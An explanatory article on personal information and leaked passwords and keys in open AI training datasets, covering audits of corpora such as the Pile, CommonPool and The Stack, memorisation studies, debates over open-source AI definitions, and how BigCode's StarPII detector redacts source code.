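# Privacy and openness in the release of AI training datasets

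## What open training datasets are for and whose information they contain

A training dataset is the collection of text, computer code or other material that a machine-learning model learns from. To train a language model, software splits text into short units called tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more likely. This takes a great deal of text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.6-terabyte dataset in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages, which a collaboration of more than a thousand people assembled to train a model called BLOOM. Most developers keep their training datasets private. An open training dataset is one whose makers publish the files, either to everyone or to anyone who accepts their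 terms. The material comes largely from web pages, shared code and conversations, so it contains a lot of personal information, which is any information about a person who is named or could be identified.

Personal information can enter a training dataset through an ordinary code file. Suppose a developer uploads a Python settings file for a side project to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file contains the developer's email address, a working database password, and a comment saying that the database runs the appointment system of a clinic in a named town. The email address is a direct identifier, a detail that points to one person by itself. The clinic and the town are indirect identifiers. Neither identifies anyone alone, but together they may, because a small clinic may have only one programmer. The password is a secret, a term that also covers access keys and tokens that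 open an account or a computer system. Files like this are common. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted about 29 million secrets newly leaked on GitHub in 2025.

Dataset builders usually collect code in bulk. Laurençon and colleagues took theirs from a copy of GitHub in BigQuery, Google's database service. They removed exact duplicates and kept files of between 100 and 200,000 characters with suitable line lengths and proportions of letters. An ordinary settings file containing a password would pass these filters, because they measure only length and the proportion of letters. Some builders also redact the code by searching for identifiers and secrets and deleting or replacing them. The makers of the StarCoder models did this with code from The Stack, a large public collection of GitHub files.

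Once a file is published, it can be copied from one dataset to another. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) examines a case in which The Stack supplied code to Dolma, a dataset of about 3 trillion tokens that was used to train the OLMo language models. Each step makes another copy. If a developer notices a password in a file and deletes the file from GitHub, the downstream copies remain, and the password works until somebody changes it. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still had not been revoked in 2026.

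### Why publish the files at all

The oldest reason to release a training dataset is that other researchers can repeat and extend the work. Laurençon and colleagues complain that most large text datasets remain unreleased, which hinders further research. Among the exceptions they cite, the Pile, an English collection, became standard training data for other groups' models, and OSCAR, text extracted from web crawls, has let researchers build models for individual languages other than English.

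Open files also save small groups the cost of crawling the web. Common Crawl, for example, copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. For part of ROOTS, the builders took pages from 539 websites from Common Crawl's archives instead of crawling the sites themselves.

Open datasets also allow outsiders to audit them. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the firm Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, about 2.67 billion pages, and tried every apparent secret on the service it belonged to. It found 11,908 that worked, spread over 2.76 million pages. The firm then contacted the service providers whose customers had leaked the most, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. None of this would have been possible with a closed dataset. Audits for bias need the same access,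 since researchers have to read a dataset to learn how it portrays a group of people.

Access to training data also matters for judging test scores. If the questions of a standard test are in the training data, a model may reproduce memorized answers, a problem known as test contamination. Rabin and colleagues needed programming tasks that the OLMo models had not been trained on, and they could say that theirs were absent from Dolma. Outsiders cannot check for contamination this way without access to the dataset.

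A published summary cannot replace a training dataset, because nobody can scan a summary for passwords. California and the European Union now require developers of generative AI to describe their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early results vague. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, lists broad categories, such as public internet sources and licensed datasets, without indicating whether they include private information. Orr also argues that even a full inventory would leave out why the builders chose the data they did. That criticism is fair, but it supports publishing documentation in addition to the files.

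### Two ways a release can hurt someone

Anyone who downloads the dataset and searches it for the word "password" will find the developer's password every time, with no skill in machine learning. Removing names does not reliably prevent this kind of harm, as two releases from 2006 showed. AOL, an internet company, published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each account name. Reporters at *The New York Times* used the searches under one number to identify a 62-year-old woman in Lilburn, Georgia. AOL withdrew the file within days, but other people had already put copies, called mirrors, online. The same year, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings, without subscribers' names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, matched some of the records to reviews posted on the film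 site IMDb. In both cases, indirect identifiers were enough for re-identification, which means working out who someone is after the direct identifiers have been removed.

Personal information in a dataset can also be exposed through a model trained on it. Models can store passages from their training data and reproduce them, which is called memorisation. In experiments reported in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the model GPT-J an empty email header 5,000 times, with no name, subject or address filled in. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data, in the internal emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

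*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measures how often models reproduce personal information from their training data. The researchers hand-checked 1,750 possible email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) from the Pile and found that 483 were real. They then gave Pythia models, which had been trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text just before each real item. The largest model they tested reproduced the exact item in 13.6% of cases, and the smallest in 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses most often, at nearly 20% for the largest model, and phone numbers rarely.

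Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that figures like these overstate the problem. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model can often guess the email address from the usual firstname.lastname pattern without having memorized it. They measured how much of each target the prompt already gave away, using models trained on a public multilingual web dataset. Their largest model completed only 1.08% of email addresses. The prompt overlapped with the address by 90% on average when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. When they considered only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to almost nothing in all 32 languages.

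This is a serious objection to the 13.6% figure, which probably includes guessed addresses as well as recalled ones. If a model can guess an address from a name, a stranger could too, so the dataset has revealed little. The objection is weaker against the Enron result because the prompt named nobody, although a model that knows a company's address format will guess some real addresses by luck. It hardly applies to secrets such as random access keys, which can't be inferred from the surrounding text, so a model that produces a correct key has almost certainly memorized it.

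Rabin and colleagues tested for leaks of secrets, email addresses and phone numbers in two situations that most studies don't separate. In the first, an ordinary user asks for a piece of code and accidentally receives somebody's information. In the second, an attacker who knows part of the training data gives the model the surrounding code and asks for the missing piece. With a single attempt per prompt, at most 0.05% of the ordinary requests and 0.63% of the attacks produced sensitive training data. After the makers of OLMo's dataset switched to more heavily filtered code for the next release, accidental disclosure over ten attempts fell from about 0.54% to 0.1%, but attackers' success rate rose by 29%, to 2.41%. These small rates are based on a few dozen responses, so the rise may not mean much. Rabin and colleagues worry that even a tiny rate would produce a steady supply of leaks in a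 service that answers millions of prompts.

Publishing a dataset creates a greater privacy risk from people who read the file than from models that repeat its contents, because an attacker who can download the file has no reason to extract the data from a model. A model can also expose the developer's details to people who were not looking for them and have never heard of the dataset.

### Why "it was already public" does not settle the matter

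Including the developer's email address in the dataset can raise a privacy concern even though anyone could already see it on GitHub. The standard argument for this comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) describes privacy in terms of expected flows of information, an account she calls contextual integrity. What people expect depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but they would be dismayed to learn that the doctor had sold the same records to a marketing company, because the recipient and the conditions are different.

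Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to training data in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* One of their examples is a developer who posts a name, address and phone number on GitHub as contact details. Those details are public, but the developer shared them in a well-defined setting, where other programmers might want to get in touch, and including them in a training dataset removes them from that setting.

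When personal details enter a training dataset, they are gathered with others that were previously scattered. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) treats this gathering as a harm in its own right. In one of its examples, an AI research tool finds the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which matters because pet names are a common answer to password-recovery questions. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers Mireshghallah and Li surveyed, fewer than 8% dealt with gathering, with inferring facts about people, or with leaks through AI agents.

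The details also become searchable. Nissenbaum notes that anyone, anywhere can now instantly find information that once sat in filing cabinets. The difficulty of finding such information used to protect people. *The Great Scrape*, a law review article on the automated harvesting of web pages, cites the US Supreme Court's recognition of a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of some public records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further and largely covers public personal data as well. The details are preserved too, so the developer can no longer take them back by deleting a page.

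The people whose information appears in training data often did not publish it themselves. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an Enron employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague for an insurance form. She did not write the email, and her husband could not consent for her. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for full public use. Taken literally, that would rule out much of the ordinary web, including much of the crawled text that makes up 38% of ROOTS. *The Great Scrape* criticizes scraping but rejects a complete ban because journalists and researchers depend on the practice.

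### Whether openness requires the data itself

Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can study and change it. People who want to apply the term to AI disagree about whether the training data must be included too. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, addresses this in its Open Source AI Definition, currently version 1.0. The definition requires the model's parameters, the complete code, and "Data Information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and list where others can get the data that is public or for sale.

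The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explain the exception using medical AI as the main example. The law may allow a hospital to train a model on patient records but forbid it to share them. If the hospital fully describes the data, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative argues that requiring complete release of the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

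Critics reply that describing the training data is not enough. Barker (2024), an open-source developer, objects that the definition does not require the full training data to be released under an open licence, and so fails in its own aim of letting people study and modify a system. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), would call a system built on personal medical data nonfree, but adds that using it "could be ethically excusable". This position keeps the label strict without pressing anyone to publish patient records. Bradley Kuhn, a long-standing free-software advocate quoted in the same slides, does not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training sets, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

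The Initiative's statements about what data developers must share are not quite consistent. In its answers to questions, it says developers must share any data that is free to copy and pass on. About a year after it published the definition, its director summed up the rule, in the Open Source Initiative's *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, as the full dataset "unless legally impossible". Under the text of the definition, developers need only provide descriptions and listings. The difference has mattered little so far, because at least three of the five systems that passed the Initiative's trial of the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5, were trained on published datasets anyway.

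A publisher that finds the developer's settings file in its data can alter the data (by redacting it, for example), limit who gets it, or withhold it. The ROOTS team opened a large part of its corpus only to people who commit to an ethical charter. Publishers can also combine these choices. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what forum users mean by "AI slop", withheld the original posts because anyone could find the posters by searching for their words. It released paraphrases instead, along with the script that had collected the posts. Other researchers can follow the argument from the paraphrases, but they cannot check it against the original posts.

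## How much personal information published datasets contain

Nobody can read a dataset of several billion items, so auditors usually estimate its contents from a sample. They draw items at random, run software that flags likely personal information, check the flagged items by hand, and scale the confirmed count up to the whole dataset. They also calculate how much the estimate could vary from one random sample to another.

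DataComp CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers use to train models that connect pictures and text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million items. To find résumés, the researchers used software to read the text inside each image and searched that text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". They found 3,770 items, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After they discarded illegible images, obvious fakes and anything that was not a résumé, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news report on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

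The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés in it imply about 168,000 in the whole. A count of rare items typically varies from one random sample to another by about its square root, which here is 13, or 13,000 when scaled to the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000, which extends about two and a half times that variation in each direction. They widened the interval a little because they were making several estimates at once.

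The range allows for chance but not for résumés that the search missed, for example because the software misread a blurry scan. Auditors therefore distinguish two measures of a detector. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, which auditors can measure by checking a few hundred of them. Recall is the share of real items that the detector finds. To measure recall, auditors have to read text that the detector did not flag, and when the items are rare, they have to read an enormous amount of it.

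The number of real items of personal information in a dataset equals the number of detections, multiplied by precision (the share of detections that are real) and divided by recall (the share of real items detected). In their 2026 study of the Pile, Subramani and colleagues detected 16.4 million email addresses and estimated from a hand check that 77% were real, which gives 12.6 million. They did not measure recall. The Pile would contain about 14 million real addresses if recall were 90%, and about 25 million if it were 50%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so 12.6 million is a lower bound, apart from any error in the precision estimate.

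### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool's makers drew on Common Crawl archives dated 2014 to 2022. In 2023 they released a table of captions and image links, and a script that downloads the images. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets more than 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, so people who downloaded the images earlier may have some that the audit didn't cover.

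The researchers searched for identity documents using keywords and Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal information. They then looked at the flagged images, because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. They confirmed credit cards with the holder's name and security code, US driver's licences, Social Security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates, mostly those of celebrities. They traced one Social Security number, on a military document, to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so the owner could not have removed it by deleting their own post.

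Hong and colleagues report that these documents and cards are present but do not estimate their number. An *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data* puts the likely number of such images in the millions. Hong and colleagues' audit does not establish that figure, though it may be correct.

Of the 168 résumé images, 112 gave a postal address. Others listed a birth date, a passport or driver's licence number, a religion, a disability or a criminal record. Some also exposed other people's information, such as referees' phone numbers and the birth dates of applicants' children. Nearly two-thirds of the résumés came from the image servers of Bing and Pinterest, so the applicants may not have put them there.

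Cameras also record where a photo was taken. About 102,000 images in the sample carried a location tag, and in a random check of 5,000 tags, 28.6% contained exact coordinates. Scaling up as for the résumés gives about 29 million images with exact coordinates in the full dataset, though Hong and colleagues do not make this estimate themselves. Around 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had somebody's full name in the file.

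The publisher's main protection was to blur faces. SCRFD, a face-detection program, marked a box around each face it found, and the download script blurs those boxes unless the user turns this off. In the publisher's own test, SCRFD had a recall of 90.5% and a precision of 75.9%. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, did better on both, at 93.8% and 86.1%.

Hong and colleagues checked what SCRFD had missed by running Rekognition on 100,000 random images and examining the 1,445 in which only Rekognition detected a face. They found human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234. At a rate of 854 per 100,000, SCRFD would have missed faces in about 109 million images across CommonPool, with a range of 100 to 119 million. This too is a lower bound, because Rekognition also misses some faces and the researchers did not count images in which SCRFD had blurred one face and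 missed another.

SCRFD had found faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it missed a few percent of the images that contain one. At CommonPool's size, that is 100 million pictures. Most of the missed faces were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels, and would be hard to recognize on their own. But 52 of the 854 missed images came with a name, and 48 showed a young child. The boxes also create a problem, because anyone who wants a collection of faces can use them to cut the faces out.

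### Counts in text datasets

Text is quicker to process than images, so researchers can run simple detectors over an entire dataset. The number of detections then has no sampling error, but it can still include false detections. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, ran Presidio and a set of search patterns over the Pile and C4, a dataset of 365 million English web pages. In the Pile, Presidio flagged 12.5 million strings as Social Security numbers, and the patterns flagged 61 million. For credit card numbers, the totals were about 742,000 and 19.1 million.

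Neither set of totals is reliable. When the researchers checked 200 detections of each type from C4, both methods scored above 98% on email addresses, but only 13% and 12% on credit card numbers. The scores measured how closely the detected text matched a real identifier. Errors included patent numbers labeled as Social Security numbers and map coordinates labeled as bank accounts.

The researchers also opened the 100 pages of C4 with the most detections. Of these, 31 were dumps of mobile phone numbers with each owner's full name and provider, eight were US voter lists with addresses and voter numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions with account numbers. A publisher could easily delete such pages, but most of the personal information would remain because it is spread thinly. About 98% of the pages with any detections had six or fewer.

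*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) extended the count to ten datasets. The researchers checked 100 examples of each type of information by hand. The largest totals came from the English part of mC4, another web dataset, with an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The researchers estimated that 66% of those phone number detections were correct. They also estimated that The Stack contained 4.3 million email addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses.

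Since several groups have counted the Pile, their results can be compared directly.

| Count for the Pile | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, 2023, Presidio | 13.3 million | 23.2 million | 15.0 million |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2023, search patterns | 13.8 million | 74.4 million | 9.3 million |
| Elazar and colleagues, 2023, extrapolated | 19.8 million | 38 million | 4 million |
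| Subramani and colleagues, 2026, corrected for false detections | 12.6 million | 0.3 million | 4.4 million |

The email counts agree reasonably well, but the highest phone number count is more than 200 times the lowest. Part of the difference arises because the 2026 detectors look only for US and Canadian numbers. The researchers also disagree about precision. Elazar and colleagues put the precision of their phone detector on the Pile at 65%, but Subramani and colleagues tested the same detector on the same dataset and measured almost zero. Subramani and colleagues sampled evenly across different kinds of source, which may explain some of the gap. They also describe how easily code fools a detector. For example, 2147483647, the largest value that a common integer type can hold, has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code. I would not rely on any phone number count for the Pile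 to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

These figures also count occurrences rather than people. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, so the same email address can be counted many times.

Counts are more reliable when researchers can compare a dataset with its source. *On the Privacy of LLMs* compared the Pile's copy of the Enron emails with the original archive and found 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in both. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a widely used collection of scanned documents and found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of them, or 4.0% of the collection, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Employers routinely used these numbers to identify staff when the documents were written. The audit also found Social Security numbers in four other datasets drawn from the same archive.

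### Working passwords and keys

Truffle Security, the firm that found nearly 12,000 working secrets in Common Crawl, tests suspected secrets with a scanner called TruffleHog, which recognizes more than 800 types of key. Leon explains in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that the scanner sends the suspected key to the service that issued it, with a request that changes nothing, such as one for the account's basic profile. The key is live if the service accepts it.

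A scanner that tests whether a key works can misread the service's reply. One service returns an error for a valid key when the account has made too many requests, and another reports success for nearly every request, so the scanner has to read the body of the reply. A server failure does not show whether the key is valid. Verification removes most false detections but does not improve recall. For example, a working password for a private server that refuses outside connections would not count as live.

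In 2026 the company applied this test to every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets, from a scan of 187 million files totalling 7.6 petabytes.

The most dangerous credentials could let an attacker add malicious code to a software update and reach everyone who installs it. Ayrey counts 349 live GitHub access tokens, 223 of which could change any code their owners could. He also counts 318 tokens for Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software. One token belonged to the founder of a widely used registry of tools for AI systems.

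Other keys give access to stores of personal information far larger than any in the datasets themselves. One gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about roughly 300 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, by the company's estimate. A search of the dataset for names or email addresses would not find these people, because the dataset contains only the key.

Many of these credentials give access to very little data, however. The scan found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the databases had names like "test" or "myfirstdatabase". The median size among those running on MongoDB, a common database system, was 2.8 megabytes, and the largest was 617.7 gigabytes.

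Keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, vary just as widely. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports 8,482 live keys in 3,394 Hugging Face datasets. Of those keys, 17.9% were root keys, which give full control of an account, including the ability to close it. The company also checked the bills it could read for accounts with leaked AWS keys from all its sources, and found that the median account had spent three cents in the previous month.

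Ayrey found 44% of the live credentials in more than one dataset. One key, which somebody had pasted into a chatbot, was in 1,131 datasets. The Stack and its copies contain 51,571 of the credentials, and the Dolma family contains 28,110.

Truffle Security sells scanning tools and timed its AWS report to coincide with a product launch, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as large. It withholds the keys and the names of the affected datasets, which protects the owners but prevents readers from checking individual findings. The scanner is open source and the datasets are public, so another group with enough computing power could repeat the scan. Ayrey also wrote that a scan of Hugging Face's newer storage buckets had already found "a vast quantity of new keys" and promised a follow-up. In early December 2026, no title in the company's list of posts, *The Dig*, matched that follow-up.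 The list did include a post about a programme to get 1.4 million live secrets revoked, with Hugging Face among the partners.

### Why the evidence comes from open publishers

All these counts come from public datasets. Ayrey notes that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama keep their training data private. Known leaks are therefore poor evidence of which developers handle personal information badly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that trains on the same web pages and code collected the same passwords, filtered them out better than the open projects did, or added private material that no open project has. Keeping the files private does at least stop strangers from searching them, which protects the people whose information they contain.

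CommonPool's publisher made the audit easier by disclosing more than it had to. Its documentation warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. It also published its face detector's error rates and the face boxes, which Hong and colleagues needed to find the unblurred faces. A publisher that had released less would have faced less criticism. Hong and colleagues recognize that audits like theirs could push developers towards secrecy, but point out that developers already disclose little about their training data.

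Audits can also help publishers directly. Dolma's makers used the work of Elazar and colleagues while building their dataset, and it helped them find bugs in their first attempt at removing duplicates.

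## Removing identifiers and secrets from source code

BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published The Stack, a dataset of source code, in 2022 and then worked out how to redact it. According to a case study in The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, BigCode worried that a model trained on the code would reproduce passwords and tokens, perhaps together with their owners' email addresses. BigCode could delete a file from the dataset on request, but nobody had a reliable way to remove a particular fact from a trained model, so it decided to redact the code before training.

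### The first version: search patterns

BigCode's first attempt relied mainly on search patterns, which describe the shape of a string. An email address, for example, is some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and a few letters. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) used one pattern for email addresses and others for IP addresses. Version numbers such as 1.2.4.1 look like IP addresses, so the researchers ignored any address of four single digits unless "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters of it. They also didn't remove private addresses, since these work only inside one network.

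Access keys have no common format, so the researchers looked for them with detect-secrets, a free scanner that combines patterns for well-known kinds of key with a test for strings that look random. The test also flagged file paths and web addresses, so they added a filter that kept only strings that looked like gibberish. Hashes, which are codes computed from a file to check that it has not changed, look as random as keys. The researchers therefore did not treat a string as a key if it had the length of a hash and appeared near words such as "sha" or "md5". To avoid corrupting files, they removed no keys from files where such words were frequent.

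Twelve BigCode members labeled 400 files to test the method. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys. Recall was above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses, but only slightly above 50% for keys. Loosening the filters caught more keys but also produced more false detections. These figures may overstate recall, because the researchers had picked the 400 files by running similar tools over 4,000. Files whose secrets the tools missed were less likely to be in the test.

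Ben Allal and colleagues then ran the method on the Python, Java and JavaScript files in The Stack. It made about 8.5 million detections, and they altered 3.3 million of 64 million files. They left names, usernames and passwords for later.

### Who labeled the code

For its next models, described in *StarCoder* (2023), BigCode trained its own detector, which required many more labeled examples. BigCode selected about 12,000 snippets to label, each roughly 50 lines long, in 31 programming languages. Because keys rarely appear in a random sample, it chose 7,100 snippets that detect-secrets or the search patterns had flagged and drew the rest at random.

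Toloka, a crowd-work company, recruited 1,399 people in 35 countries to label the snippets. Some were not programmers, and Toloka's *BigCode project* (2023) explains how they could do this. Each worker took a quiz on every type of information and received tasks only for the types they were good at. Each task covered one type, so every snippet went through seven labeling projects. Other workers checked the labels three to five times. The work took 4,349 hours over four days.

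BigCode set the pay at $7.30 an hour and admitted workers only from countries where that sum bought as much as $16.50 did in the United States, the highest minimum wage there at the time. The average worker spent 3.1 hours on the task and earned about $27, or nearly $9 an hour, probably because Toloka paid out the unspent budget as bonuses. More than a thousand workers were shown real passwords and addresses so that these could be hidden. Toloka acknowledges the privacy concern but answers that the code was already public.

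The workers marked 22,950 names, usernames, email addresses, keys, passwords, IP addresses and account IDs. For names, usernames and email addresses, they also noted whether the item was an invented example or part of a licence header, the notice at the top of a file that names the copyright holder. BigCode checked 300 of the files by hand and found that the account ID labels were right only about half the time, so it dropped them.

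For keys, the paper lists the workers' recall in the same check as 91% and their precision as 78%, but the card for BigCode's *PII dataset* labels the two columns the other way round. The workers therefore missed either 9% or 22% of the keys, depending on which source is correct.

### How StarPII works

BigCode's detector, StarPII, is built on a small language model of about 125 million parameters. BigCode first trained this model to fill in tokens hidden at random from code, which taught it to use the text on both sides of a gap. BigCode then added a layer that marks each token belonging to one of six types of identifier or secret, trained the result on about 7,900 labeled files, and kept another 4,000 for testing.

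This version found only 53% of the keys in the test. The training files contained just 171 keys, so BigCode used two earlier models to label another 18,000 files and kept the labels predicted with fairly high confidence. Many of the key and password labels were still wrong, so BigCode kept only those with a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" in the preceding 100 characters. It trained StarPII on the automatic labels first and the human labels second, and recall on keys rose to 81%.

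| Type | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | StarPII: precision | StarPII: recall | Items in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 1,742 |
| IP address | 71.3% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 93.9% | 521 |
| Name | – | – | 86.5% | 97.4% | 1,298 |
| Password | – | – | 70.9% | 96.0% | 148 |
| Key | 3.6% | 49.2% | 62.4% | 80.8% | 118 |
| Username | – | – | 52.2% | 74.8% | 346 |

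Email addresses are easy to detect because almost nothing else in source code looks like one. Keys are harder because they look the same as hashes or encoded image data, and only their use makes them secret. A password can be an ordinary word, and often the only clue is the text before it. StarPII finds 96% of passwords, probably because programmers tend to write "password =" beside them, but almost 30% of the strings it flags as passwords are not passwords. For keys, it makes about six false detections for every ten correct ones.

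The search patterns' precision on keys was close to 80% in the SantaCoder test and below 4% in this one. Many of the new errors came from languages such as Go and C#, which the first test had hardly covered. StarPII's scores could also drop on unfamiliar code. Its recall on keys was measured on only 118 examples, so sampling error alone could make that figure about seven points too high or too low. More than half of the labeled files came from a search with older tools, which favors the kinds of key those tools recognize.

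BigCode added rules to reduce false detections before it ran StarPII on the full training set. It ignored secrets shorter than four characters, keys shorter than nine, and keys that did not look like gibberish. It accepted names only if they contained a space. As before, it skipped private IP addresses and those of well-known name servers. It also stopped trying to redact usernames in code, because StarPII confused them with parts of file paths. Each of these rules lets some real identifiers through, and the scores in the table seem to predate them.

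### One file before and after

Here is an invented version of the clinic's settings file.

```python
# Copyright (c) 2022 Dana Whitlock
# Appointment database, Alderbrook clinic. Ask Dana before changing.
ADMIN_EMAIL = "dana.whitlock@alderbrook.example"
DB_HOST = "10.0.4.12"
DB_USER = "dwhitlock"
DB_PASSWORD = "Heron-4471-lake"
API_KEY = "q7ZtR2vX9mKp4LsW"
```

If StarPII detects everything it should, the redacted file looks like this.

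```python
# Copyright (c) 2022 <NAME>
# Appointment database, Alderbrook clinic. Ask Dana before changing.
ADMIN_EMAIL = "<EMAIL>"
DB_HOST = "10.0.4.12"
DB_USER = "dwhitlock"
DB_PASSWORD = "<PASSWORD>"
API_KEY = "<KEY>"
```

The password and the key are gone, which matters most. "Dana" remains because it is a single word, and the username, which contains her surname, remains because BigCode does not redact usernames in code. The clinic's name also remains because StarPII does not look for indirect identifiers.

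StarPII will not detect everything. At 98.9% recall, it would miss about 46,000 of the 4.3 million email addresses that Elazar and colleagues estimated were in The Stack.

Ayrey counted 51,571 live credentials in The Stack and its copies. If all of them were keys and StarPII found 81%, about 9,900 would remain, with a range of 6,200 to 13,600 because the 81% comes from a small test. Repeated keys are harder to remove, because a key that appears in five files stays hidden only if StarPII finds it in all five. If its misses were independent, that would happen about a third of the time.

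### What redaction breaks

Replacing identifiers and secrets with placeholders can do more damage in code than in an essay, because code has to run. If a test checks that two customers with different email addresses get separate accounts, it will fail once both addresses become `<EMAIL>`. If a file's hash is mistaken for a key and replaced with `<KEY>`, a program that checks the downloaded file against that hash will reject the file.

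The choice of replacement affects how much code breaks. A placeholder, such as `<EMAIL>`, is a label that shows what kind of data was removed. In SantaCoder, BigCode used surrogates, which are invented but realistic values. It replaced each email address with five random characters followed by "@example.com", so the result was still a valid address. In StarCoder, it switched to placeholders for everything except IP addresses, each of which it replaced with one of five private addresses. Code that reads an IP address therefore still works, though two different servers have a one-in-five chance of getting the same address.

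I think placeholders are safer for a published dataset because readers can see what the publisher removed, though surrogates are better for code that has to run. A model trained on placeholders will tend to write them, which is a nuisance to programmers but does not expose anyone.

A language model can also choose a replacement that suits the surrounding text. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite more than 20,000 generated sentences containing 108 types of personal information. To measure precision, they put the same digits into other sentences as harmless numbers, such as scientific measurements. Gemini had 99% recall and 80% precision, compared with 53% and 52% for a commercial detector. These scores are for sentences, but the researchers also report gains on real codebases. In the worst case, rewriting takes about a third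 of the computation needed to train a model on the same data.

Redaction can also remove authors' credit. The labeled sample contained 3,105 names in licence headers and 2,795 in the rest of the code. BigCode had recorded which names were in licence headers because authors put them there voluntarily, so they may not need hiding. But the detector was poor at telling the two kinds apart, and BigCode trained StarPII without the distinction. None of the later rules exempts licence headers, so Dana Whitlock loses her copyright line, even though many open-source licences, including the popular MIT licence, require anyone who copies the code to keep that notice.

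Mistakes like these matter more in a published dataset than in private training, as *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, explains. A company training its own model can leave a suspicious string in the file and not train the model to predict it. If the string was harmless, this may not hurt the model. A publisher has to delete the string, so all later users lose it even if it was harmless.

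### Whether StarPII is out of date

Other developers have adopted StarPII unchanged. IBM used it, with the same placeholders, for the models in *Granite Code Models* (2024). BigCode used it again for its next generation of models, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that neither StarPII nor the redaction rules changed. However, the paper lists usernames among the items StarPII removed from source code, which contradicts the earlier decision to leave them in. In 2026 Hugging Face redacted version 3 of The Stack with the "same model and filtering as v2".

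There appears to be no published test of StarPII on recent code or newer key formats, and Hugging Face gives no recall figure for version 3. Recall is likely to be lower there, because the labeled snippets came from files that BigCode had downloaded by June 2022, and version 3 contains code up to August 2025. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the number of newly leaked secrets rose 34% in 2025 and that the kinds of secret have changed as programmers build with AI.

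StarPII's automatic training labels also included keys and passwords only when a telltale word appeared shortly before them. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) found that conventional scanners miss working secrets because they rely on nearby keywords and assumptions about where a key begins and ends. Semgrep sells security software and did not test StarPII, but a detector trained on such labels could easily have picked up the same weakness.

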